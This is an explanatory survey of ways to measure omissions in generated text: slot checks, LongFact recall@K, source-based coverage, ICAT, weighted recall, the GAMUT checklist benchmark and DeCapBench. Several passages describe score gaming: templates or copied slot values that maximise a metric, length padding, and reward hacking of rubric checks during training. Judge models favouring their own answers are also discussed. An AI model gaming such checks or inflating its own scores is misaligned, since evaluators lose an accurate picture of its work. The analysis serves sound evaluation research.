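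The script used hand-written search patterns for the ways people express each value. These work well on the output of neural systems like TGen, which tend to repeat common phrases. The script made two mistakes in the 400 outputs that Dušek and colleagues read, but it got at least one slot wrong in 39 of 200 human-written texts. Someone also has to write new patterns for every subject.

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, replaced the patterns with a test of textual entailment, which asks whether one text implies another. They used RoBERTa, a language model already trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The check has three steps:

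1. A simple template turns each slot into a sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub."
2. The model estimates whether the generated text entails that sentence. If entailment isn't the likeliest of the three labels, the slot counts as omitted.
3. To find additions, the model runs in the other direction and estimates whether all the slot sentences together entail the generated text.

In their example, the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gives the riverside slot an entailment probability of 0.97, so that slot passes. The pub slot gets 0.04 and counts as omitted. The reverse check flags the remark about kids, which has no basis in the data. Dejl and colleagues use the same kind of test to find missing atomic facts in free text.

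Dušek and Kasner compared both methods with expert labels. The counts below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall they report. A text is faulty if the experts found a missing, added or wrong slot.

| Texts | Faulty | Patterns: faults caught | Patterns: false alarms | Entailment: faults caught | Entailment: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 outputs of TGen | 38 | 38 | 2 | 36 | 7 |
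| 200 human-written texts | 80 | 80 | 23 | 50 | 30 |

On TGen's outputs, the entailment check agreed with the experts 97.8% of the time, but a check that passed every text would have agreed with them 90.5% of the time. On the human-written texts, agreement fell to 70%, and most of the faults the check missed involved the value "restaurant". With that value ignored, the check caught 97.6% of faulty texts, but agreement rose only to 76.5% because the check still raised many false alarms.

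The two methods make different mistakes. The script marked family-friendliness as missing from a text that offered food "for all the family", because no pattern covered that phrase. The entailment model handled it correctly, but often failed when a text interpreted a value instead of repeating it. It rejected "cheap" for a price of less than £20, and treated "adult only" as made-up information when the slot said the venue was not family-friendly. In a test on encyclopedia data, it also wrongly reported an omission because a sentence about Asterix lacked the database label "comicsCharacter".

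Dušek and Kasner also examined 100 E2E outputs on which the two methods disagreed. The entailment check was right in 45 cases and the script in 34. Their largest test used the script as the reference, so the 93% agreement they report for it probably understates the entailment check's accuracy.

### Slot checks on current language models

Large language models rarely drop a fact from a short input. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on turning sets of one to nine facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. A judge model, Kimi K3, found missing facts in 0.3% to 0.5% of outputs from the two largest models and in 7.1% to 9.7% of outputs from the three smallest. Within each range, the rate depended on whether the model had taken the input to be true, fictional or false.

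Such low rates are sensitive to errors by the judge. Kochelka and colleagues had people score texts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input. They measured agreement between people and models with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On 108 texts not used to tune the judge's instructions, Kimi K3 reached 0.71 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview only 0.35. Faithfulness covers invented facts as well as omissions, so these figures don't show how well either model finds omissions alone.

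Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, trained small open models to label each input fact as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list any extra facts in the text. To create omissions for training and testing, they added facts to the input and left the text unchanged. On test pairs built from encyclopedia data, the trained models had F1 scores between 92.4 and 97.6 out of 100 for omitted facts. GPT-5.1, prompted without further training, scored 81.7. The trained models had an advantage because the same procedure produced their training and test data.

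All these checkers were worse at finding extra facts than missing ones. GPT-5.1 scored 18.0 on extra facts, and the trained checkers scored between 66.8 and 82.2. Missing facts are usually harder to find, but they are easier here because the input lists the expected content, while the checker has to extract extra facts from the text itself.

Some current evaluations don't look for omissions even though the input data are available. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has a judge quote each error from the text and label it as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. Omissions don't fit this format because there are no words to quote. By contrast, *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) asks a judge whether the text leaves out any input fact.

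### Templates and the choice of content

A program can get a perfect score by filling in a fixed template: "[Name] is a [type] near [place]. It has a [rating] customer rating." One entry in the E2E challenge, a contest built on the restaurant data, used a small set of hand-written templates. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports that the pattern script rated all of the entry's outputs complete and correct. The entry was also the most repetitive of the 21 systems compared. It used 143 distinct three-word sequences across the 630 test inputs, while a sample with one human-written text per input had 5,166. The repetition probably helped its score, since the patterns had few phrasings to cover.

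The template texts did inform the reader, so this isn't gaming in the full sense. People who compared outputs with the input data ranked the entry between second and fourth for overall quality. A bare list of slot values would be a clearer case of gaming, and it would probably match many of the patterns too. Kochelka and colleagues guard against this by having their judge count copied input as an error.

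The opposite failure is fluent text that conveys little of the input. Raters who had not seen the input found one entry the most natural, but only 5% of its outputs were complete and correct, according to the script. When other raters saw the data alongside the text and judged overall quality, the same entry was in the bottom two.

SER weights every slot equally, unlike the checklists discussed later, and counts any missing slot as an error. That is reasonable for eight facts about a restaurant. But a weather station may record the temperature every hour, and a report that listed all 24 readings would have perfect recall and be tedious to read. Reiter writes that in most generation tasks he knows, the text is meant to summarise the data. If a system has to choose what to report, Dušek and Kasner recommend checking only for invented content, unless the evaluator can supply the facts that the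 system should have selected.

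## Counting facts in long answers

Slot checks work because the input lists everything the text should include. A question such as "What happened at Chernobyl in 1986?" has no such list, so an evaluator can count the true facts in the answer or build a list from other texts on the subject.

### Recall at K

Wei and colleagues chose to count in 2024, when they published LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions on 38 topics that call for long answers. Their scoring program, SAFE, splits an answer into atomic facts. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes, it then uses GPT-3.5 and Google searches to check them. If S is the number of supported facts, recall is

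$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

where K is the number of supported facts that earns full recall. F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and precision.

Suppose K is 64, and two answers about Chernobyl contain only true statements. One gives the 20 facts that matter most, including the safety test, the explosion, the evacuation and the spread of fallout. Its recall is 20/64, or 0.31. The other gives 64 minor facts about the power station, such as the opening dates of its reactors, and never mentions the explosion. Its recall is 1.00. A different K doesn't help:

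| K | 20 main facts | 64 minor facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 178 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The answer that leaves out the explosion never scores lower, because the formula uses only the number of facts. Both answers have a precision of 1.00, so precision doesn't distinguish them either.

K also has no obvious value. Jafari and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues took the median number of claims from a group of models, so the target depends on how much those models wrote. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100, and *RAPID* (2025) uses 300 to penalise articles with few facts. The choice strongly affects the score. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original LongFact test, had an F1 of 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178.

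LongFact's procedure adds an instruction to every question to give as many details and examples as possible, so it is reasonable to reward an answer for having more facts. For an ordinary question, the same score mostly rewards length until the answer reaches K facts. Dejl and colleagues add that the score doesn't identify the missing facts, so nobody can use it to repair an answer.

### Comparing an answer with source texts

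Dejl and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, build the list from a set of source texts. They tested three methods. Each produces one set of relevant statements that the answer covers, A_in, and another that it doesn't, A_out. The score is the share covered:

$$S = \frac{|A_{\text{in}}|}{|A_{\text{in}}| + |A_{\text{out}}|}$$

The number of statements can vary from question to question, whereas AutoNuggetizer keeps at most 20 nuggets.

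The first method compares statements in pairs:

1. A language model splits the answer and each source text into atomic facts.
2. It rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, and splits any that still contain two claims. "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" becomes two facts.
3. It rates each source fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, and the program drops those below 3.5. A rating of 3 means that a fact could go into an extended answer but isn't needed in a short one.
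4. It decides, for each pair of facts, whether one entails the other. It skips pairs in which both facts come from the answer.
5. The program merges source facts that entail each other, so that repetition doesn't count twice. A source fact is covered if a chain of entailments leads to it from any fact in the answer.

The relevance filter deals with the Chernobyl problem. If the judge gives the reactors' opening dates a relevance rating of 2, the filter removes them from the list, and an answer made up of such facts covers almost none of the facts that remain.

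The fourth step is expensive. With |A_R| facts in the answer and |A_C| relevant facts in the sources, the model has to judge

$$2\,|A_R|\,|A_C| + |A_C|\,(|A_C|-1)$$

relations. The first term covers answer–source pairs in both directions, and the second covers pairs of source facts. An answer with 20 facts and sources with 60 require 5,940 judgments. If the sources have 120 facts, the number rises to 19,080.

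In the second method, a model reads the evaluated text and each source and writes questions that cover their content. It then merges duplicates and drops irrelevant questions. Next, it answers each remaining question separately from each text, giving several answers if the text supports several and none if the text doesn't address the question. Finally, it compares the answers. Those drawn from the sources take the place of source facts, and each counts as covered if something in the evaluated text implies it. This takes less computation than the pairwise method because the model compares only answers to the same question. The model also reads each text as a whole when answering, while the pairwise method judges isolated sentences.

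The third method uses a single prompt. The model receives the question, the sources and the answer, and lists which relevant facts the answer covers and which it omits.

In one of their examples, the question is whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. According to one source, it doesn't, and Microsoft later announced the end of support. According to the other, it runs. The evaluated answer is only "yes". The single prompt listed one covered statement and two missing ones, for a score of 0.33. The question method also detected that the answer left out the first source, but it wrongly listed two statements about Windows 11 as missing, although the original question hadn't mentioned Windows 11.

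### How well the three methods work

Dejl and colleagues ran each method with five open-weight language models on two datasets of conflicting texts. One of them, WikiContradict, pairs Wikipedia passages that contradict each other. It also has model-written answers, which people labelled by whether the answer used both passages, one or neither. A correct method should give a score of 1 to answers that used both passages, a score between 0 and 1 to those that used one, and 0 to those that used neither. Dejl and colleagues scored 1,200 of these answers and counted how often the score matched the label, which they call the label match rate.

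The ConflictBank test has 500 cases. Each has one machine-written text that supports a true fact and three that support a false alternative. The answer under test states either the fact or the alternative, so it should cover only the texts that agree with it. The match rate here is the average of a strict check, which requires exact scores, and a looser check, which requires only that the texts that agree with the answer score higher than the rest.

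The pairwise method did worst with every model on both datasets. On WikiContradict, the single prompt beat the question method with four of the five models, and the difference for the fifth was not statistically significant. On ConflictBank, the question method did better with three models and the single prompt with one. The highest match rate averaged over both datasets was 0.85 for the single prompt, using Llama 4, and 0.81 for the question method, using gpt-oss-20b.

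These rates show that a method can detect an omission, but they are weaker evidence that it measures how much was left out. For a WikiContradict answer that used one passage, scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both count as a match.

Dejl and colleagues therefore also read the lists themselves for 50 WikiContradict cases, without knowing which method had produced each one. The lists were fully correct in 24 cases for the pairwise method, 33 for the question method and 44 for the single prompt. This is a strict test, since one bad statement makes the whole output count as incorrect. The pairwise method's most common error was to put a statement in the wrong list, probably because it judged statements without their context. The question method often missed relevant facts or listed the same one twice.

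The single prompt, the simplest and cheapest method, did surprisingly well, but its results depend more on the model used. The standard deviation of its average match rate across the five models was 0.044, compared with 0.009 for the question method. With gpt-oss-120b on ConflictBank's longer texts, it sometimes failed to match facts that were worded differently. It also provides less information, returning only two lists, while the other two methods record which facts imply which and can work out the smallest set of facts that would complete the answer.

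WikiContradict may be an easy case for it too, because each question had only two passages and a model had already summarised them. Open questions about what is missing give poor results on clinical notes, as a later section describes.

Dejl and colleagues then scored answers to 500 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, using the best version of the question method and the best version of the single prompt. The same five open-weight models wrote the answers. For each question, every model received summaries of three web pages and an instruction to be comprehensive.

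| Model | Question method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (highest) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (lowest) | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The same models came first and last under both methods, although some of the differences between models were small. The estimates of how much was missing differed more: gpt-oss-120b left out 29% of the relevant content by the question method and 17% by the other. Dejl and colleagues think the question method gives lower scores because it breaks the sources into more facts. A score of 0.71 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

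The methods also don't account for how reliable a source is, so an answer loses points for leaving out a false claim that appears in one of the sources. Because the score has no precision term, an answer that copied all three summaries should get close to 1. Dejl and colleagues advise caution about using such scores to improve a model's answers directly.

### Scoring subtopics instead of facts

An answer about the health effects of coffee could list a dozen benefits and no risks. Counted fact by fact, it might look fairly complete. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, use this example to argue for scoring broader subtopics. Their program, ICAT, splits an answer into claims and looks for support for each one in a collection of web pages or through a web search. It discards unsupported claims, matches the rest to a list of subtopics, and calculates

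$$S_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{\text{subtopics with at least one supported claim}}{\text{all subtopics on the list}}$$

It then combines this with precision in an F-score. If the subtopics for Chernobyl were the cause, the explosion, the evacuation, the health effects and the clean-up, the 64 minor facts would cover none of them.

The list of subtopics can come from people or from a language model, which writes up to ten. Samarinas and colleagues compared three versions of ICAT on 50 search queries from an older TREC contest, whose organisers had written up to seven subtopics for each query. Four models from 2023 and 2024 answered the queries, and three crowdworkers marked which of the contest's subtopics each answer covered. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83. Llama 3.1 70B did ICAT's automatic matching. The table gives the correlation between ICAT's coverage scores and the crowdworkers',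 where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| Version | Source of subtopics | Matching of claims to subtopics | Fixed web collection | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAT-M | People | People's labels on web pages | 0.20 | – |
| ICAT-S | People | Language model | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| ICAT-A | Language model | Language model | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Even the best correlation, 0.53, is moderate and accounts for only 28% of the variation in the human scores, though Samarinas and colleagues call the agreement strong. ICAT-M probably does badly because it finds a page that supports a claim and then credits the claim with every subtopic on that page. A claim about the benefits of coffee could get credit for covering the risks as well.

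The fully automatic version is harder to judge because it scores answers against its own subtopics, while the crowdworkers used the contest's. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the two lists differ. Samarinas and colleagues thought the model's lists were more complete. Human raters found about 96% of the generated subtopics relevant, but that measures precision and doesn't show that the lists include everything important, which is necessary for detecting omissions. Samarinas and colleagues also warn that scores may be inflated if similar models write the subtopics and the answers, because the models could overlook the same things.

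ROUGE did much worse, with a correlation of between −0.09 and −0.06 with the human scores. However, the reference was only the subtopics strung together, which no good answer would resemble.

With web search, the four models covered between 50% and 56% of the contest's subtopics. When ICAT checked the same GPT-4 answers against web search instead of the fixed collection, the share of claims it counted as supported rose from 34% to 75%. Coverage rose only from 45% to 55%, perhaps because a subtopic needs just one supported claim. That also makes the score easy to raise, since a single sentence saying that coffee can cause anxiety would cover the subtopic of risks as fully as a careful paragraph.

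### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues keep individual facts, drawn from retrieved documents, but weight them by the judge's ratings of relevance (r) and centrality (s) that the first section introduced. Both ratings run from 1 to 5, and the weight of a fact is

$$w = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Jafari and colleagues normally set both to 1, so weights run from 0 to 2.

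Suppose the list for Chernobyl contains the 20 main facts, each rated 5 on both scales, and the 64 minor ones, each rated 2. Each main fact then has a weight of 2, and each minor fact has a weight of 0.5.

| Score | 20 main facts | 64 minor facts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at K = 64 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Unweighted recall on the list of 84 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Weighted recall | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Recall after dropping facts that weigh less than 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

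Weighting ranks the right answer first, but only by a small margin, because there are so many minor facts. Removing them from the list has a much larger effect. Jafari and colleagues allow for this by keeping only the highest-ranked facts, up to a fixed number or above a minimum weight.

The centrality ratings need more testing. Jafari and colleagues define centrality as a property of the topic, separate from relevance to the question. Yet they ask the judge to rate how important a sentence is "for answering the query", which is close to relevance. They also didn't compare the judge's ratings with human ratings.

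The evaluation covered six models on 200 LongFact questions. The recall figures below give every fact equal weight. The last column is a rough estimate of each model's supported claims per answer, calculated from the reported averages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Claims per fact on the list | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 8.1 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 5.2 | 15 |
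| Mistral 7B | 35.5% | 37.9% | 4.6 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.5% | 34.7% | 5.3 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 31.8% | 4.7 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 30.3% | 4.1 | 11 |

Gemini made over 50% more claims than GPT-4o mini, but its recall was only 1.8 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower. Even so, a plain count of supported claims ranks the six models in nearly the same order as recall does. Counting may therefore be tolerable for comparing models over many questions, though six models are too few to be sure, and counting can still fail badly on a single answer.

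Recall was far lower on the other two sets of questions, at 3.0% to 10.9% for biographies and 4.4% to 8.5% for general how-to and reference questions. Precision for biographies was also only 6.3% to 14.1%. The models are unlikely to have invented nine-tenths of what they wrote. For every model and set of questions, most of the claims that failed lacked support in the retrieved documents, and far fewer contradicted them. The documents probably left out many true facts, in which case the answer keys built from them, which averaged 7 to 11 facts, did too.

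Jafari and colleagues also measured recall for the most important fact alone and for the top five. The models included these more reliably than the full list, so weighting all facts equally probably exaggerates how much important content they leave out.

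## GAMUT: a checklist for open-ended questions

Two people asked which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient might name entirely different dishes and both give a good answer. A list of required facts can't allow for that. If it requires seven dishes and each person names two of them, both get a recall of 2/7. The list can't test order either, so an account of how the bicycle reached its modern form can put every milestone in the wrong sequence and still get full recall.

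In July 2026, the technology company Meta released GAMUT, a benchmark meant to handle both cases. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Its 1,813 questions are the kind that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view, such as what technique gives a pastry its flaky layers. Each comes with a photo and a checklist of about 15 items.

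### From item types to checks

The answer key for each question exists in two versions. The first, the meta-rubric, describes what a complete answer contains and how its parts are organised. Fixed rules then turn the meta-rubric into a plain checklist for the judge. There are five types of item:

| Item type | Content | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact, such as what the object is | One check |
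| Strict list | A set in which every member is required, such as a dish's core ingredients | One check per member |
| Flexible list | A pool of acceptable options, of which an answer needs enough | One or two checks for a minimum number, plus checks for naming more |
| Process | Steps whose order matters | One check per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | A connection or contrast, such as how one option compares with an alternative | One check for the related thing, plus one per aspect of the connection |

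A list or process can also include a general point that no single item or step conveys. For example, cooks may make a dish with any of several meats, but always a red meat. That point becomes a separate check.

Each item also has one of three importance tiers. Answer-Critical items must appear in a correct answer, Valuable items clearly improve the answer, and Context items provide helpful background. A check for required content keeps its item's tier, while a check for an extra, such as an optional step or a particular option from a flexible list, drops one tier.

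Chen and colleagues give the example of an Answer-Critical flexible list of seven dishes. The rules turn this list into one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", which lists all seven dishes, and seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. Any two dishes satisfy the requirement, and naming more earns extra credit. Naming a dish outside the seven doesn't affect the score. If a list has more than seven options, the rules replace the separate checks with higher minimums, such as 8 of 15 and then all 15, because a check for every option would overwhelm the rest of the checklist.

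The order check for a process applies only to the steps that an answer mentions. An answer with two of six steps can pass it if those two are in the right order, but it fails the separate checks for the four missing steps.

### Scoring an answer

The checks are written as yes-or-no questions, but the judge chooses between four verdicts: the answer meets the check, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With M, P, S and C for the number of checks that get each verdict, the score for a tier is

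$$s = \frac{M + \lambda P + \mu C}{M + P + S + |\mu|\,C}$$

Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and μ to −2. A contradiction therefore subtracts two points and counts as two checks in the denominator. Scores run from −1 to 1.

Suppose a tier has six checks, and an answer meets three, partially meets one and misses one. Its score then depends on the sixth:

| Sixth check | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
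| Met | (4 + 0.5) / 6 | 0.75 |
| Missing | (3 + 0.5) / 6 | 0.58 |
| Contradicted | (3 + 0.5 − 2) / 7 | 0.21 |

A wrong statement loses more than twice as many points as a right one gains. To maximize its expected score in this example, a model should answer the sixth point only if its answer has at least a 69% chance of being right. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of frontier models, uses a completeness score that gives zero for both missing and contradicted items, so a model never loses points by guessing.

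The overall score is a weighted average of the tier scores, with weights of 0.6 for Answer-Critical, 0.3 for Valuable and 0.1 for Context. If a question has no checks in a tier, the other tiers share its weight. If they share it in proportion to their own weights, a checklist that contained only the seven dishes would have weights of 2/3 and 1/3. An answer with two of the dishes would then score 0.76, and an answer with all seven would score 1.00. An answer with two suitable dishes that aren't on the checklist would score zero.

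Fixed tier weights also prevent many minor facts from outweighing a few important ones. In the Chernobyl example from the previous section, weighted recall put the main facts narrowly ahead of the minor ones, 0.56 to 0.44. If the main facts were Answer-Critical and the minor ones Context, GAMUT's weights would give 0.86 and 0.14. However, every check within a tier counts the same.

### Why use yes-or-no checks?

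Chen and colleagues argue against giving the judge the meta-rubric and asking for a grade, because a judge who has to weigh coverage, importance and order all at once falls back on an overall impression, which varies from judge to judge.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, provides some evidence for this. It first had language models score answers on a few broad qualities. Replacing those scores with a fixed checklist for each question raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The judges became more consistent with each other, but the test included no human experts, so it doesn't show whether they became more accurate.

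In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), nine human annotators and three language-model judges checked reports from AI research tools against checklists. When each check was either met or not met, agreement between judge and annotator was 0.72 to 0.76 on an F1 measure averaged over the possible verdicts. With "partially satisfied" as a third option, agreement fell to 0.53–0.57. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, since choosing between three verdicts is harder than choosing between two, but they suggest that partial credit is difficult to judge. GAMUT also has a partial verdict, which its main judge used for 9% to 14% of checks, depending on the model.

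Splitting an answer key into checks may matter less than having a good answer key at all. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin (2026) had language models grade answers to Taiwanese exam questions. On a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, reliability was 0.880 with the official answer and detailed criteria, 0.888 with the official answer alone, and 0.628 with neither. An official answer is a reasonable standard for an exam question, but a single reference answer to a question about dishes would bring back the original problem, because a judge might mark down answers that list different dishes.

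The results for overall grades also depend on the scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that language models' grades were usually closest to people's on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of the inconsistency of overall grades may therefore come from a poor choice of scale.

### How the checklists were made

The photos come from an existing collection, and about 80% of them were taken with smart glasses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed questions for each photo, and annotators accepted, revised or discarded them. Gemini then researched each question on the web, wrote the meta-rubric and converted it into checks. In a second pass, it checked its sources and searched again for missing items. A small team at Meta revised the checks by hand, Gemini refined them again, and the team did a final round. On average, a checklist has 5.9 Answer-Critical checks,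 5.8 Valuable checks and 3.5 Context checks. Web sources support 94% of the checks.

Chen and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that a flat list would misrepresent 98% of the questions. That figure counts every question with at least one item that isn't simple knowledge, including strict lists, but a strict list becomes one required check per member, just as it would in a flat list. The stronger evidence is that 86% of questions have a flexible list and 17% have a process, though both figures are partly a result of instructing Gemini to look for incomplete lists and processes in its drafts and fill them in.

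People checked everything, but started from Gemini's drafts. Chen and colleagues say they used an in-house team because general annotators could not improve on those drafts. Sharma and colleagues had people write all 2,593 of their checks from scratch to avoid anchoring.

### Results

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows results for seven of them, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. All figures are percentages. The four verdict columns and the first score are for questions with photos.

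| Model | Score | Met | Partially met | Missing | Contradicted | Text-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1 | 11.5 | 30.5 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7 | 12.6 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 39.8 | 8.7 | 47.2 |
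| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 17.7 |

The best score was 58.7%. These are results from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

Every model missed about 4 to 16 times as many checklist points as it contradicted. This comparison somewhat undercounts errors, because the judge records an error only if it conflicts with something on the checklist. But even the best model omitted 29% of the points.

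The overall score reflects contradictions as well as omissions. Qwen3-VL 235B, an open-weight model, met 39.4% of checks and GPT-4o met 29.7%, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher because it contradicted fewer. Claude Opus 4.8 similarly finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro despite missing more checks. The share of checks a model misses shows more directly how much it leaves out.

Models probably leave out some content because they fail to recognise the object in the photo, since a model that mistakes one plant for another is unlikely to list the right uses. Chen and colleagues therefore rewrote 1,806 of the questions to name the object and removed the check for identifying it. Every model improved, and the best score rose to 73.7%, so even the best model's answers were well short of complete when the question named the object.

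Chen and colleagues report that having to identify the object lowers scores by roughly the same amount across models. But the gains from not having to identify it ranged from 6.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 22.3 for GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from third place to fifth. The order of the models stayed broadly similar, but the two versions aren't interchangeable for comparing models with close scores.

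### What agreement between judges shows

Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write the questions and checklists, served as the main judge and scored highest of the 14 models. To test whether the choice of judge affected the results, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL 235B score all the answers again. Claude ranked the models in the same order as Gemini, and its scores were within 1.8 points of Gemini's. Both judges gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.7%, so there is no sign that Gemini inflated its own score.

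Qwen gave every model a higher score. The largest increases were for the two Qwen models, 11.0 points for itself and 9.3 for the smaller one, which moved up two places. Qwen may score its own family more generously, or it may penalise contradictions less, which would also raise these two scores most because those models had the most contradictions.

Other studies have found that checklists don't prevent favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checks written by people, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after correcting for how strict it was in general. On a separate instruction-following test, checklists produced much less bias than asking a judge to pick the better of two answers, but about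 as much as asking for a single score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank medical answers and found nearly the same bias with explicit criteria as without them. The close match between Gemini and Claude on GAMUT is therefore reassuring, but the checklist format doesn't guarantee it.

Swapping judges tests only the judging, because all three judges used the same checklists, which started as Gemini's drafts. If Gemini tends to include the same facts in its checklists as in its answers, it has an advantage under any judge. Web sources and human revision should reduce this advantage, but their effect is unknown. Three of the top four models were from the Gemini family, which could reflect this advantage or better answers. Scoring the models on checklists drafted by people or another company's model would help separate the two explanations.

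Agreement between judges also doesn't show that their verdicts are right, and Chen and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the wording of a check can predict a judge's verdict even without the answer, so judges could agree partly because they react to the same wording. Chen and colleagues also report agreement only for scores averaged over all questions. Averaging can hide disagreement about single answers, as it did with AutoNuggetizer.

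### Length and unlisted statements

GAMUT has no penalty for length, and statements unrelated to any check don't affect the score. A model could answer the question about dishes with a list of 40, including all seven on the checklist and 33 that don't contain the ingredient, and still get full marks. The penalty for contradictions might not apply, because naming a wrong dish doesn't contradict a requirement to name two right ones.

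Chen and colleagues do not analyse answer length, so it is unclear how much length contributed to the ranking. Length does affect scores on similar benchmarks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same cases. The median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other, and both models' scores rose with it. Sharma and colleagues found modest correlations (0.24 to 0.28) between length and score for two of their three research tools. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for presence checks when developers train models on checklists.

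Longer answers may score higher because they contain more of the required information, which a completeness benchmark should reward. Jhen-Ke Lin found no sign that judges with an answer key preferred length for its own sake. But a reader who wanted two dishes has to search all 40 to find them. The clinical benchmark therefore also reports scores adjusted for length. HealthBench Professional deducts about 3 points out of 100 for each 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system.

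## DeCapBench: scoring image captions against detailed human descriptions

A GAMUT question is about one object in a photo, while a detailed caption should tell someone who can't see the image what it shows. A checker can't count a caption's omissions against the image directly, so someone first has to write a reference description. Anything missing from that description can't be counted as an omission from the caption.

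For years, most reference captions were too short to show what a generated caption left out. Those in COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday photos, average 11 words. Suppose the reference for a photo is "A man walks a dog along a beach", and one program writes exactly that. Another program adds that the man carries a white cane and that a sign behind him warns of quicksand. Both captions have a recall of 1.00, because the reference mentions neither the cane nor the sign. If precision requires statements to match the reference, the more informative caption has lower precision.

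Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced DeCapBench in *Painting with Words*. It scores captions against 400 detailed descriptions written with human annotators.

### How people write detailed references

Asking people for a long description isn't enough to get a detailed one. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators who type their descriptions tend to cover a few conspicuous things, and that they could also paste in text from a model. Four datasets from 2023 and 2024 used different methods to get more detail.

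*A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Densely Captioned Images (DCI) dataset. A program outlined the objects in each image and their parts. Workers who had passed a qualification test described these regions one at a time, starting with those that contained no smaller ones, and then described the whole image. The text averages 1,111 words per image, but most of it describes single regions. The descriptions of whole images average about 145 words, according to *DOCCI* (2024), which presents another of the four datasets. DOCCI's annotators first wrote brief notes on the main objects and their attributes, then combined the notes into a draft. They aimed for a description that put the most important information first, like a newspaper article.

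In *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, drafts a caption for each object and one for the whole image. An annotator corrects and extends these drafts, and one or two more annotators then revise the result in turn. Working in sequence, annotators produced a single description about 20% longer than the roughly 170 words each wrote when working separately, and they spent 30% less time. The drawback is anchoring, as with GAMUT's checklists. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may steer annotators towards certain objects or phrases.

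For PixMo-Cap, Deitke and colleagues asked annotators to describe each image aloud instead of typing, for at least 60 seconds (later 90), with seven questions as prompts. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model that couldn't see the image edited the transcripts into a caption. Annotators gave far more detail this way and took less time. The recordings also showed that they hadn't copied a model's caption.

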